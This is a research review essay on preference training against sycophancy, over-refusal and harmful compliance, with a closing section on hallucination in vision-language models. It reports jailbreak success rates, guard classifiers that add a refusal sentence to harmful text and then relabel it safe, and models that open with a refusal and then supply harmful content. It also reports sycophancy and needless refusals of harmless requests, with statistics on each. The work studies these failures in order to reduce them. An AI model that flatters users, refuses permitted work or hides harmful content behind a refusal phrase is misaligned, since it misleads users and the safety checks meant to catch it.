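The jailbreak experiments in the same paper suggest the same thing. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in text meant to get round a model's refusals, such as a role-play. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but fulfilled when jailbroken, so every rejected response was a real failure. They mention no such filter for sycophancy. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, DPO did about as well as BCT or better on all five models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful attacks fell from 67.8% to 3.5% with DPO, 2.9% with BCT and 52.2% with ACT.

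Training also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. The share it answered from a set of harmless requests written to look harmful fell from 98.1% to 63.8% after DPO and 73.1% after BCT, but only to 95.2% after ACT. The set has just 105 requests, and none of the training data showed the model when to comply. Still, the rejected responses that helped against attacks also seem to have made DPO's over-refusal worse.

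Irpan and colleagues also tried training on the rejected responses alone. They could not get this to work even after much tuning, and left it out of their results.

### Unlearning flattery

Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) did get something close to it to work in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*. They used 400 prompts in which an invented user describes their life and opinions, then asks a contested question. One user, a conservative from Texas, asks whether government policies should support religious values. They told the model to be a sycophant, collected its answers, and removed that instruction from the prompts for training.

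Their starting point was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is roughly DPO with the chosen response deleted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\Delta(y_l \mid x)$ is again the change in log-probability since training began, this time for the flattering answer $y_l$, so the loss falls as that answer becomes less likely. It doesn't specify a better answer, so a model that produced gibberish could also have a low loss. Ling and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the model wrote when told not to be a sycophant, so the method trains mostly, but not only, on negatives.

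They compared unlearning with DPO and with self-play, a method that contrasts a model's own answers with better ones. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers for both DPO and self-play. It also wrote the rejected answers for DPO, but the rejected answers for self-play were the model's own flattering answers, which unlearning also used as negatives. The scores below are the percentage of answers that match the user's stated view, averaged over questions about language technology, politics and philosophy. Random guessing would score about 45.

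| Training | Author of the negatives | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's balanced answers | – | 75.3 | 84.8 |
| DPO | GPT-4o | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Self-play | The model | 90.3 | 85.5 |
| Unlearning (NPO) | The model | 63.6 | 88.5 |
| Unlearning, improved version | The model | 49.0 | 77.5 |

The comparison is probably unfair to DPO, which appears to do much worse here. At the paper's batch size, one pass over 400 pairs is about six updates, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of the one for fine-tuning. A model whose score only moves from 90.4 to 90.5 has hardly trained. Comparing DPO with self-play should show whether a model's own negatives are better than GPT-4o's. On Qwen they helped by about five points, but on Llama neither method had any effect.

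An ablation that removed the flattery instruction is more informative. A version of unlearning that corrects for answer length scored 49.8 on Llama and 79.2 on Qwen with the instruction, and 70.8 and 86.7 without it. In the latter case, the negatives were presumably the model's ordinary answers, which already agreed with the user about nine times in ten. So the instruction made better negatives even for a model that usually agreed without it.

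Flattering answers elicited this way also tend to open with a stock phrase such as "You are absolutely right!" Ling and colleagues measured how much each token contributed to the update and found a sharp spike at the start of the answer. A model can make the whole answer very unlikely just by dropping the opening phrase, and still agree in the next sentence. Their improved version gives the first 15 tokens at most a tenth of the normal weight. This lowered the scores by only 0.8 points on Llama and 1.7 on Qwen. Doubling the weight on the opening instead raised them by 3.8 and 2.6 points, so the opening phrase did interfere with training but was not the main obstacle.

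The gains shrank when Ling and colleagues moved to questions of fact. On 1,000 trivia questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama accepted 41.0% of the suggestions before unlearning and 38.7% after it. Qwen's rate fell from 63.6% to 56.5%. On matters of opinion, Llama's agreement had dropped by some 40 points. Agreeing with a user's politics and accepting a user's wrong trivia answer are apparently rather different habits.

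### Putting the weight on the words that differ

Stock openings are one example of a wider problem with DPO, which treats every word of a response alike even when only a few words carry the error. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, encountered this problem with Chinese-language models that hold practice conversations with autistic children. When a child gives a wrong answer or changes the subject, a therapist is supposed to stay neutral and guide the child back, because praise would reinforce the mistake. The models tended to praise the child or follow the new subject.

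To elicit sycophantic answers, a language model wrote wrong and evasive replies for the child in real therapy conversations, and a therapist model responded to them. If the therapist model's answer was sycophantic, it became the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 changed as few words as possible to make the chosen one. If the therapist model answered correctly, its answer became the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 wrote a sycophantic version to reject. Some rejected responses are therefore the therapist model's own, and others are GPT-4.1's. An expert in autism therapy removed the bad pairs, which left 912 pairs for training and 182 for testing.

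Suppose the child says that bananas are blue. The rejected response is "Well done, bananas are blue" and the chosen one is "Look again, bananas are yellow". Both contain "bananas are", but after different openings, so the two terms don't cancel in the DPO margin. Plain DPO makes "bananas are" less likely after "Well done", which does nothing to stop the praise. Lai and colleagues replaced the log-probability of the rejected response with a weighted sum:

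$$\log \pi^{w}(y_l \mid x) = \sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

The weight $w_t$ is 2 for words that appear only in the rejected response and 0.5 for words that both responses share. The chosen response keeps its normal weights. A shared opening would cancel exactly in plain DPO, but TD-DPO pushes its probability up slightly, as ordinary fine-tuning would.

A therapist with three years' experience judged the test answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% were free of sycophancy after fine-tuning on therapy conversations, 87.9% after DPO and 92.9% after TD-DPO. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two models, where TD-DPO scored about nine points higher than DPO.

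The two methods differed more in their side effects. DPO raised the average length of Qwen's answers from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens and the share of repeated four-word sequences from 1.0% to 4.1%. TD-DPO's answers averaged 7.8 tokens, with 0.3% repetition. Lai and colleagues attributed the rambling to the DPO model becoming much less likely to stop at the end of an answer. They also tried pairs made without telling GPT-4.1 to keep its edits small. With these pairs, DPO scored 2.7 points lower and TD-DPO 4.4 points lower, so closely matched pairs helped with both losses.

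In all of these pairs, though, the child is wrong or evasive, so a therapist model that never praised any child would get a perfect test score.

### When the user is right

If the user is mistaken in every training example, a model can learn to reject whatever the user suggests. A test in which the user is also always mistaken won't distinguish this habit from good judgement. A model can also learn to agree with whatever the user suggests. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers as well.

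An early attempt to train sycophancy away, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), tested whether models would reject false sums that a user endorsed, but not whether they would accept true ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested whether models fine-tuned to disagree with wrong users would accept correct answers from users. In 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong, a hesitant user ("I am not sure") suggested the right answer. The fine-tuned Llama 2 accepted only 35.2% of these corrections, Mistral 27.4% and Qwen2.5 46.7%.

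With a prompt to think step by step and no anti-sycophancy training, the same three models accepted between 61% and 75% of the corrections, but they also gave in to wrong users far more often. With the paper's own method, which rewards each step of reasoning that brings the model closer to the truth, models accepted 65% to 80% of the corrections and still resisted wrong users better than with the fine-tuning. Learning to resist bad corrections therefore doesn't always make a model less able to accept good ones, though it may usually do so. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared a range of models and simple fixes that need no training, and found that sycophancy and justified changes of mind rose and fell together.

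Consistency training has the same weakness. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with BCT, ACT and two related methods. On questions that the models got wrong on their own, they suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half of the time. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. Depending on the method, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

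About a fifth of the users in their training data were right, so including some correct users is clearly not enough. The effect depends on the answer the model learns to give them. BCT always trains the model toward its own clean answer. For Gemma 2 2B, that answer disagreed with the correct user in 144 of 239 cases, so in those cases the training taught the model to overrule a user who was right.

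The problem gets worse with elicited negatives. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user says "I think it's Canberra". If the model switches to "Canberra", Irpan and colleagues' recipe would make "Sydney" the chosen response and "Canberra" the rejected one. Their training data avoids this only because every user in it prefers a wrong answer. To include users who are right, a researcher has to know the correct answer and swap the pair, so that "Canberra" is chosen and repeating "Sydney" is the error. The model then no longer supplies its own labels, which was one of the method's advantages.

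Gupta and colleagues tried correcting the targets for BCT, without any rejected responses. The models stayed more willing to follow correct suggestions but also gave in more to wrong ones. Preference pairs might do better, though Gupta and colleagues did not test DPO. They cite earlier work in which preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion, and a benchmark on which fine-tuning with the same targets did not teach this.

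Ling and colleagues checked for overcorrection and found almost none. On the trivia questions, Llama followed 92.9% of correct suggestions before unlearning and 92.8% after it, and Qwen's rate was just as stable. But unlearning had barely changed how Llama treated wrong suggestions on those questions, so there was little correction that could have gone too far. Lai and colleagues also trained and tested on a separate dataset with both correct and incorrect user suggestions. TD-DPO handled 73.5% of them properly and plain DPO 70.8%, well below the 92.9% on children who are always wrong.

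Gupta and colleagues also tested the models with the cue, the user's opinion, at the very end of the prompt. In training, it had always come before the question. With the cue at the end, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama follow them slightly more than before. ACT may have done poorly because its loss only trains the tokens that follow the cue. BCT doesn't have this limit, and spreading the cues over four positions in training made it more effective for cues at the end of the prompt, though on Llama this halved the benefit for cues at the start.

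### From facts to advice

Many people ask language models for relationship advice, where questions have no correct answer. Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions or self-image in such conversations. Ordinary preference data may encourage it. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were more emotionally validating than the rejected ones. Removing such pairs might not be enough, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that a model can learn sycophancy from pairs that look neutral.

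Models endorse the user by default, so Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, got negatives easily but had to elicit the *chosen* responses. In one example, a busy researcher asks whether it is all right to have an AI write their conference reviews. The model lists people with a stake in the matter, including the researchers who submitted the papers and the person in charge of the reviews. It then writes ten answers, some normally and some from one of these people's point of view. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each person, and the user, could accept each answer. An answer that everyone accepts becomes the chosen response, and one that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected one.

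The main measure is how often a model endorses what the user did, counting only answers that take a clear side. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user about half the time. Qwen3-8B did so 82.6% of the time before training and 48.9% after it. The untrained model took a clear side in only 11.5% of its answers and the trained one in 28.2%, so both percentages are based on fairly few answers.

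Plain DPO achieved little of this. In a preliminary test where people endorsed 52.7% of users, a model trained with it on the same kind of pairs endorsed 80.2%. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response lowered the rate to 57.3%. As in Irpan and colleagues' comparison on the larger models, widening the gap between the probabilities of two answers worked less well than training the model towards the better one.

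As a side effect of that term, the trained model sometimes replied as if it were a character in the user's story, describing its own hurt feelings. It did so in 26.7% of its answers to users who said they meant to harm someone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training objective, but the data probably contributed, since some of the chosen responses came from a model speaking for an injured party. Those responses combined good judgement with that tone of voice, and the model learned both. An extra round of training against these in-character replies reduced them to 4.9%.

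None of these papers takes a model trained on factual cues and tests it on advice. The closest is a baseline in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues copied the approach that works for facts, but used a human answer in place of the answer key. They chose endorsing answers when the human had endorsed the user and critical answers when the human had criticised the user. After three passes, DPO ranked every training pair correctly, but on new requests for advice the model endorsed users 89.4% of the time, no better than before training. For users with harmful plans, where the critical answer was always the chosen one, the same method cut endorsement from 52.3% to 8.4%.

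DPO could teach the model to criticise everyone in a group, but not to work out who deserved it. This is the same failure as learning to contradict every user, and it is harder to avoid when the questions ask for advice. A single stranger's reaction is a much noisier label than the answer to a trivia question, so a model can memorise the training pairs without learning a rule that generalises to new users.

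Training the model to stay neutral didn't solve the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used DPO to favour answers that took no side, and the resulting model almost never openly endorsed a harmful plan. But when a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied "Your feelings are valid" and didn't mention the cheating.

Their own method does make models take sides, sometimes wrongly. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, models using the method cleared 34.1% of the users whom readers had blamed, down from 75.0%, but they also blamed more of the users whom readers had cleared.

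## How are harmful answers and needless refusals elicited for refusal training?

Refusal training needs rejected responses that include both harmful answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones, because training against only one of these mistakes encourages the other. If every rejected response is a harmful answer, a model can avoid them all by refusing everything. Similarly, training a model to resist mistaken users can make it contradict users who are right.

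### One model with opposite instructions

Small models were bad at ranking their own answers in 2023, because two answers to the same prompt were often equally poor and the choice between them was mostly noise. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) gives an example in which both answers help a user damage someone's reputation, but the scoring model still rates one higher.

Their alternative was to add a short description of the assistant to each conversation, such as "harmless" in one copy and "harmful" in the other, and have the same model answer both. They used the first answer as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one, without scoring either. They kept the wording of the two copies nearly identical so that the answers would differ mainly in harmfulness, an early precaution against surface artefacts. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and used them on just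 over 40,000 conversations.

RLCD trains a preference model on these pairs and uses it as the reward for reinforcement learning on LLaMA-7B. Human raters compared methods on a scale where the two scores add up to 9. When a 7B model wrote the data, RLCD scored 5.62 for harmlessness against 3.38 for the same training with scored pairs. It effectively tied with fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, 4.51 to 4.49, although GPT-4 preferred RLCD in 69.7% of its comparisons. On ordinary requests for help, where an "unhelpful" assistant supplied the rejected answers, raters preferred RLCD to fine-tuning, 5.73 to 3.27.

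Raters therefore saw almost no benefit from the harmful negatives but a large benefit from the unhelpful ones. That benefit may come partly from reinforcement learning, which the fine-tuned model didn't get.

Yang and colleagues also kept RLCD's answers but had a model relabel them. When the 7B model did the relabelling, GPT-4 preferred the outputs of the model trained on the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With a 30B judge, the figure was only 54.6%, and GPT-4 slightly preferred the relabelled version on requests for help. As with images, eliciting errors is most useful when no good judge is available.

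None of these tests used harmless requests that look dangerous, so they don't show whether RLCD made needless refusals more common.

### Pairs for both mistakes

Nvidia's report on one of its open models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes a recipe with negatives for both mistakes.

| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe answer, written under a prompt that encourages one | An unsafe answer, which a jailbreak template provokes or a classifier finds among answers to the plain request |
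| Safe | An ordinary answer that passes a safety classifier | A refusal, which a refusal template provokes |

Only some of the unsafe answers used as negative examples are deliberately elicited. The others are mistakes a model made on a plain request, and a safety classifier can find them if the model complies with harmful requests often enough.

Five open-source models write candidate responses to each request. Filters keep only safe answers as chosen candidates and only unsafe answers or needless refusals as rejected ones. The final pair combines one random response from each group, so the two responses can come from different models, and neither has to resemble what Nemotron would write.

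In DPO, such off-policy negatives could easily be useless. Nvidia instead used the pairs, along with human preference data, to train a reward model. The reward model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reads a request and two answers, reasons about them, and scores each for helpfulness. Nemotron then writes 16 answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that score well. The elicited negatives never enter Nemotron's own loss and only have to teach the reward model what a bad answer looks like. Using five models to write them probably helps, because the bad answers then don't all share one model's style.

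Combining the two halves also prevents a reward model from doing well by favouring refusals everywhere, because a refusal is right in one half and wrong in the other. The model has to take the request into account, though it could still do so crudely, for example by treating every mention of a weapon as harmful.

How well the pairs work is unknown. The results table in *Nemotron 3 Nano* covers knowledge, reasoning, tool use, conversation, long inputs and multilingual ability, but not safety or over-refusal. Nvidia also doesn't compare the model with one trained without the pairs.

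The report does test DPO on a different mistake, calling a tool such as a Python interpreter when none is available. After only 50 training steps, the rate of such calls on a set of hard science questions fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.15% to 69.19%. The rejected responses included the model's own unwanted tool calls, so the result is some evidence that training on a model's own errors helps. However, the training pairs also rewarded correct answers. Nvidia left DPO out of the released model's training because reinforcement learning did about as well.

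The report on the model's successor, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes a more direct approach. The synthetic safety pairs no longer appear in its list of data for the reward model. Instead, one part of the reinforcement learning targets needless refusals and another targets jailbreaks. For the jailbreak part, Nvidia collected prompts that had often succeeded against an early version of the model. The model answers these prompts during training, so the mistakes that training discourages come from a nearly current version of the model itself.

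Nvidia also used a wider range of responses than answering or refusing. For each safety-related prompt in the fine-tuning data, classifiers helped pick a type of response, such as pointing to a helpline, refusing with a short explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring the rest. The main results table again has no safety scores.

### The decision or only the opening words?

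When a request is harmful, the chosen response usually opens with a refusal and the rejected one with compliance, so the first few words are enough to tell them apart. Ling and colleagues found that stock openings received an outsized share of the update when they trained against flattery, and refusals have even more predictable openings. Two papers from 2026 show how a system can open a refusal correctly and still get the rest wrong, though neither trained on elicited negatives.

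In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a response is harmful. They first audited two datasets used to train them. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train are labeled "harmful". The data contains almost no responses with both a refusal and harmful content, so a guard trained on it could learn to treat a refusal phrase as proof of safety.

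To test this, they added a refusal sentence to each of 282 harmful responses, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The table shows how often at least one of three refusal sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful, and how often at least one of three other sentences, such as a fact about France, did the same.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentence | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
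| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Added text that expressed a refusal more completely changed more verdicts, so the guards weren't simply reacting to one keyword. Switching off a small set of attention heads and neurons cut the average rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards that also label refusals still recognised real ones about as well, so this shortcut is at least partly separate from that ability.

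The link to training data is only a correlation, because Feng and colleagues didn't retrain a guard with the missing examples added. The better results with Aegis2 may have a different explanation. Its developers added 5,200 safe responses that explain the danger, offer an alternative or change the subject, as well as some that refuse outright. Training a guard on such varied safe responses may weaken the shortcut even without examples of refusals that contain harm.

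Pairs like Nvidia's could leave the same gap. They include refusals as chosen responses to harmful requests and as rejected responses to safe ones. But a template that provokes full compliance will seldom produce an answer that refuses and then gives harmful content, so the reward model may rarely be trained on one. Filtering could make this worse, because a classifier with this shortcut might label such an answer safe and let it into the chosen responses. Nvidia developed the last two guards in the table, which are much less affected, but it doesn't say in its report which classifier it used.

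The audit doesn't show that any of this happens in practice. Guards learn from labels on single responses, while reward models learn from comparisons. Feng and colleagues didn't test reward models or the chat models that developers train with them.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found a similar problem in models that write text. They studied services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 300 harmful examples. They gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped the requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal.

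| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refused at first, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when answers were almost certain to open with a refusal, about two-thirds of them went on to give harmful content. A test that checked only the opening words would have counted those answers as safe.

Even after fine-tuning, the models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models and trained simple classifiers on their activations. In the later layers, these classifiers separated the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.97, even though the models complied with about 97% or more of the harmful requests in a separate test.

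Their proposed defence adds two terms to the loss on the customer's data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The service provider computes both extra terms on eight harmful requests of its own. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer have moved from those of the original model. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens of a complete, fixed refusal. Across five models and three tests of requests for malicious code, attacks succeeded on average 95.1% of the time after undefended fine-tuning and 23.1% of the time with the defence. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test, so training on the whole refusal seems to help beyond protecting its first token.

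This defence trains the model towards refusals without using rejected responses, but it suggests a weakness in the usual rejected responses. If a rejected response complies from its first word, the model can learn to separate the pair by the opening alone, which can shrink the pair's training weight to almost nothing before the later tokens have changed much. If the rejected response began with the same refusal as the preferred one and then complied, only the continuation would be left to train on.

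Tian and colleagues didn't test such pairs, and their results don't show that preference training caused the weakness. Fine-tuning on harmful answers might undo a refusal no matter how the model learned it. Negative examples in which the model complies immediately can be useful. DPO with such examples greatly reduced successful jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that experiment didn't include later fine-tuning on harmful data.

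### Harmless features that come to trigger refusals

Over-refusal can arise even when all the training examples are correct. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests. But the refusal rate for harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, rose alongside it during training and passed 20%.

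Their explanation uses an approximation for how training on one prompt affects another. If a training step teaches the model to refuse prompt $x$, the change in its probability of refusing a different prompt $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts respond to changes in its parameters. It is large when an update that changes the answer to one prompt also changes the answer to the other. Lu and colleagues tracked $K$ for the first token of the answer and found that it stayed high between harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming words. Teaching the model to refuse the first kind therefore also pushed it to refuse the second.

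Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues add a stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. They report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety. However, the 250 harmless prompts in this stage come from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest is also one of their five tests of over-refusal, so the other four are better evidence.

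*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless features that harmful requests share with the harmless requests models refuse. One harmful request in the paper begins "Can you help me" and asks for a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse it also links refusal to polite requests for help and to making videos.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm but keep everything else. An "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, with most of its refusal behaviour removed, refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites before refusal training. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100% of them and 96.4% of much looser paraphrases. When training also included ordinary Alpaca examples with answers, the model still refused 71.4% of the rewrites but only 45.4% of the loose paraphrases, so the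 refusals spread more to requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

The researchers then paired the rewrites with helpful answers and used them as training examples. They compared training on 248 of these matched examples with training on about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, using the same harmful requests and refusals in both runs. The table gives results for the Llama model. OR-Bench's hard set contains harmless requests that models are especially likely to refuse, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests.

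| Harmless examples in training | Refused, OR-Bench hard set | Refused, school maths | Refused, database queries | Complied, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 16.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 generic | 99.9% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched | 59.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, though the model complied with more harmful requests. Xue and colleagues reduced the over-refusal that training had caused, but the model still refused more than half of the hard harmless set. The pattern was similar on a Qwen model and with reinforcement learning, where compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose more, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

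The generic examples may have been a weak baseline. A model just trained on 22,000 answered questions would not normally refuse 96% of school maths problems, and Lu and colleagues saw nothing that extreme with a similar mixture. The papers use different models, tests and weights on refusals, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Both papers still support matching the harmless requests to the harmful ones.

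These 248 examples are answers to imitate, not rejected responses. The same reasoning suggests that needless refusals would make better negatives if they came from harmless versions of the harmful requests. A provoked refusal to explain photosynthesis would teach a model little, since few models refuse that question. A provoked refusal to help with a genuine testimonial video would target the trigger directly. Xue and colleagues did not train on such negatives.

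### Provoking refusals to train towards them

A provoked refusal can also be the response the model should learn. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) builds on ThinkSafe, which gives a model a harmful request along with an instruction to refuse. If a separate classifier accepts the response as a refusal, the method fine-tunes the model to give that response to the request without the instruction. Nvidia instead provokes refusals of safe requests and uses them as negative examples.

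The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. On the first attempt, about a fifth of the 40,293 harmful requests produced no acceptable refusal. Discarding these would probably have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried them with progressively stronger instructions until only 0.2% still lacked an acceptable refusal.

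Training on these refusals alone raised the refusal rate on political manipulation from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also cut unsafe responses on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The model had written all of these refusals itself, so on-policy examples don't prevent over-refusal if every example is a refusal.

Harmless examples reduced over-refusal, and it mattered which model wrote the answers. In a separate comparison, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% when another model had written the answers to harmless requests and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written them. López-Ávila and colleagues also generated harmful requests together with harmless counterparts on the same subject. As with the refusal triggers, these close matches taught the model what not to refuse. Adding them to the training data cut refusals of the harmless counterparts in a held-out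 test from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

The WildGuard classifier accepted the refusals for training and also measured the final refusal rates. Feng and colleagues found it the guard most vulnerable to refusal phrases. Adding a refusal sentence made it relabel 51.5% of the harmful responses in their test from compliance to refusal. If Qwen3-8B sometimes refused and then complied, WildGuard could have accepted those answers for training and later counted similar ones as successes.

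## Do elicited errors resemble the errors a model makes in ordinary use?

Researchers who elicit errors generally assume that these errors reflect the model's own habits. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), which provokes hallucinations in vision-language models that reason before they answer, describes its methods as simulating the model's inherent behaviour. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the mix of error types in elicited and ordinary output, or by checking how likely the unaltered model is to make each elicited error.

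### Measuring the resemblance

To compare the mixes, a researcher sorts a sample of natural errors and a sample of elicited ones into the same types. The overlap between them is

$$O = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of natural errors that belong to type $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of elicited errors that do. An overlap of 1 means the mixes are identical, and 0 means they have no type in common. The numbers in this example are invented:

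| Error type | Natural errors | Elicited errors | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong colour | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong count | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The overlap is 0.70, but wrong colours are only a sixth as common in the training data as among the model's real errors. The overlap also depends on how finely the researcher sorts errors into types. If invented objects and wrong colours counted as one type, it would rise to 0.95 without any change in the errors. This is one reason to be cautious about RHIO's finding that natural and induced errors fell mostly into the same broad types.

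A mismatch between elicited and ordinary errors can be deliberate, since some errors do more harm than others and deserve more practice, but an unintended mismatch is a danger. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that using a single negative fails to teach a model about other kinds of error. The paper's method uses several varied images as negatives, but the concern applies equally to answers.

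The other measure is the probability that the unaltered model gives to the elicited error when the prompt is clean. The probability of a whole response is hard to interpret, because even an ordinary answer is very improbable. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about one in five billion. The probability at the point where the error begins is more useful, such as the probability of a mistaken "fork" after a clear picture and the words "a knife and a". If it is 5%, users will regularly see the mistake, but if it is one in a million, they almost never will, and training against it will fix little.

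Elicited errors can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a collection might contain only plausible forks and no miscounts, or the right share of miscounts, all of them absurd.

### Do models invent objects because they neglect the picture?

Adding noise, masking objects and blocking attention to the image are all based on the assumption that a model invents objects when it relies on language habits instead of visual evidence. If so, a model should attend less to the image when it names an invented object than when it names a real one.

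On average, it does, but *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that the average is misleading. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 photographs and measured its attention to the image at each object word, averaged over all the heads in layers 5 to 18 and over the 20 image patches that received the most attention.

Attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and invented objects tend to appear later than real ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared words at the same position, the invented objects received as much attention as the real ones, or more, at most positions. Such a reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. A small example with invented numbers shows how it arises:

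| | Attention when named early | Attention when named late | Share named early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 10 | 4 | 80% | 8.8 |
| Invented objects | 11 | 5 | 20% | 6.2 |

Invented objects get one unit more attention at both positions. Their average is still lower, because most of them appear late, when attention to the image is low for every word. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid y] = \sum_t p(t \mid y)\, \mathbb{E}[A \mid y, t]$$

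where $A$ is attention to the image, $y$ records whether the object is real or invented, and $t$ is the position. The averages can differ just because the positions $p(t \mid y)$ do.

Repetition also distorts the comparison. The model attends to the image more when it first mentions an object than on later mentions, and it repeats real objects more often, which lowers the average attention for real objects at any given position. When Zohrabi and colleagues looked only at first mentions, most of the difference between real and invented objects disappeared. In the last ten layers, though, invented objects sometimes received more attention than real ones even on first mention.

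These results weaken the idea that models invent content because they neglect the picture, but they don't refute it. Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not whether that information is useful. A model could attend strongly to an irrelevant patch of the picture while its language habits determine the next word.

An average over hundreds of heads can also hide what individual heads do. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector that uses each head's attention separately, along with the model's confidence and the position and repetition of each word. It separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.935, which fell to 0.828 when they replaced the attention data with random noise.

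### Heads that favour text

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, looked for the attention heads most involved in hallucination. They removed one head at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how much less likely the model became to write words for invented objects, compared with other words. In the 20 heads with the strongest effect, total attention to text was 5.1 times total attention to the image, compared with 1.5 times in the 20 heads with the weakest effect.

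The strongest heads also had attention patterns more like those of Vicuna-7B, the language model from which LLaVA was built. The cosine similarity was 0.81 for these heads and 0.69 for the weakest. One would expect this if some heads kept their earlier attention patterns when developers attached the vision encoder.

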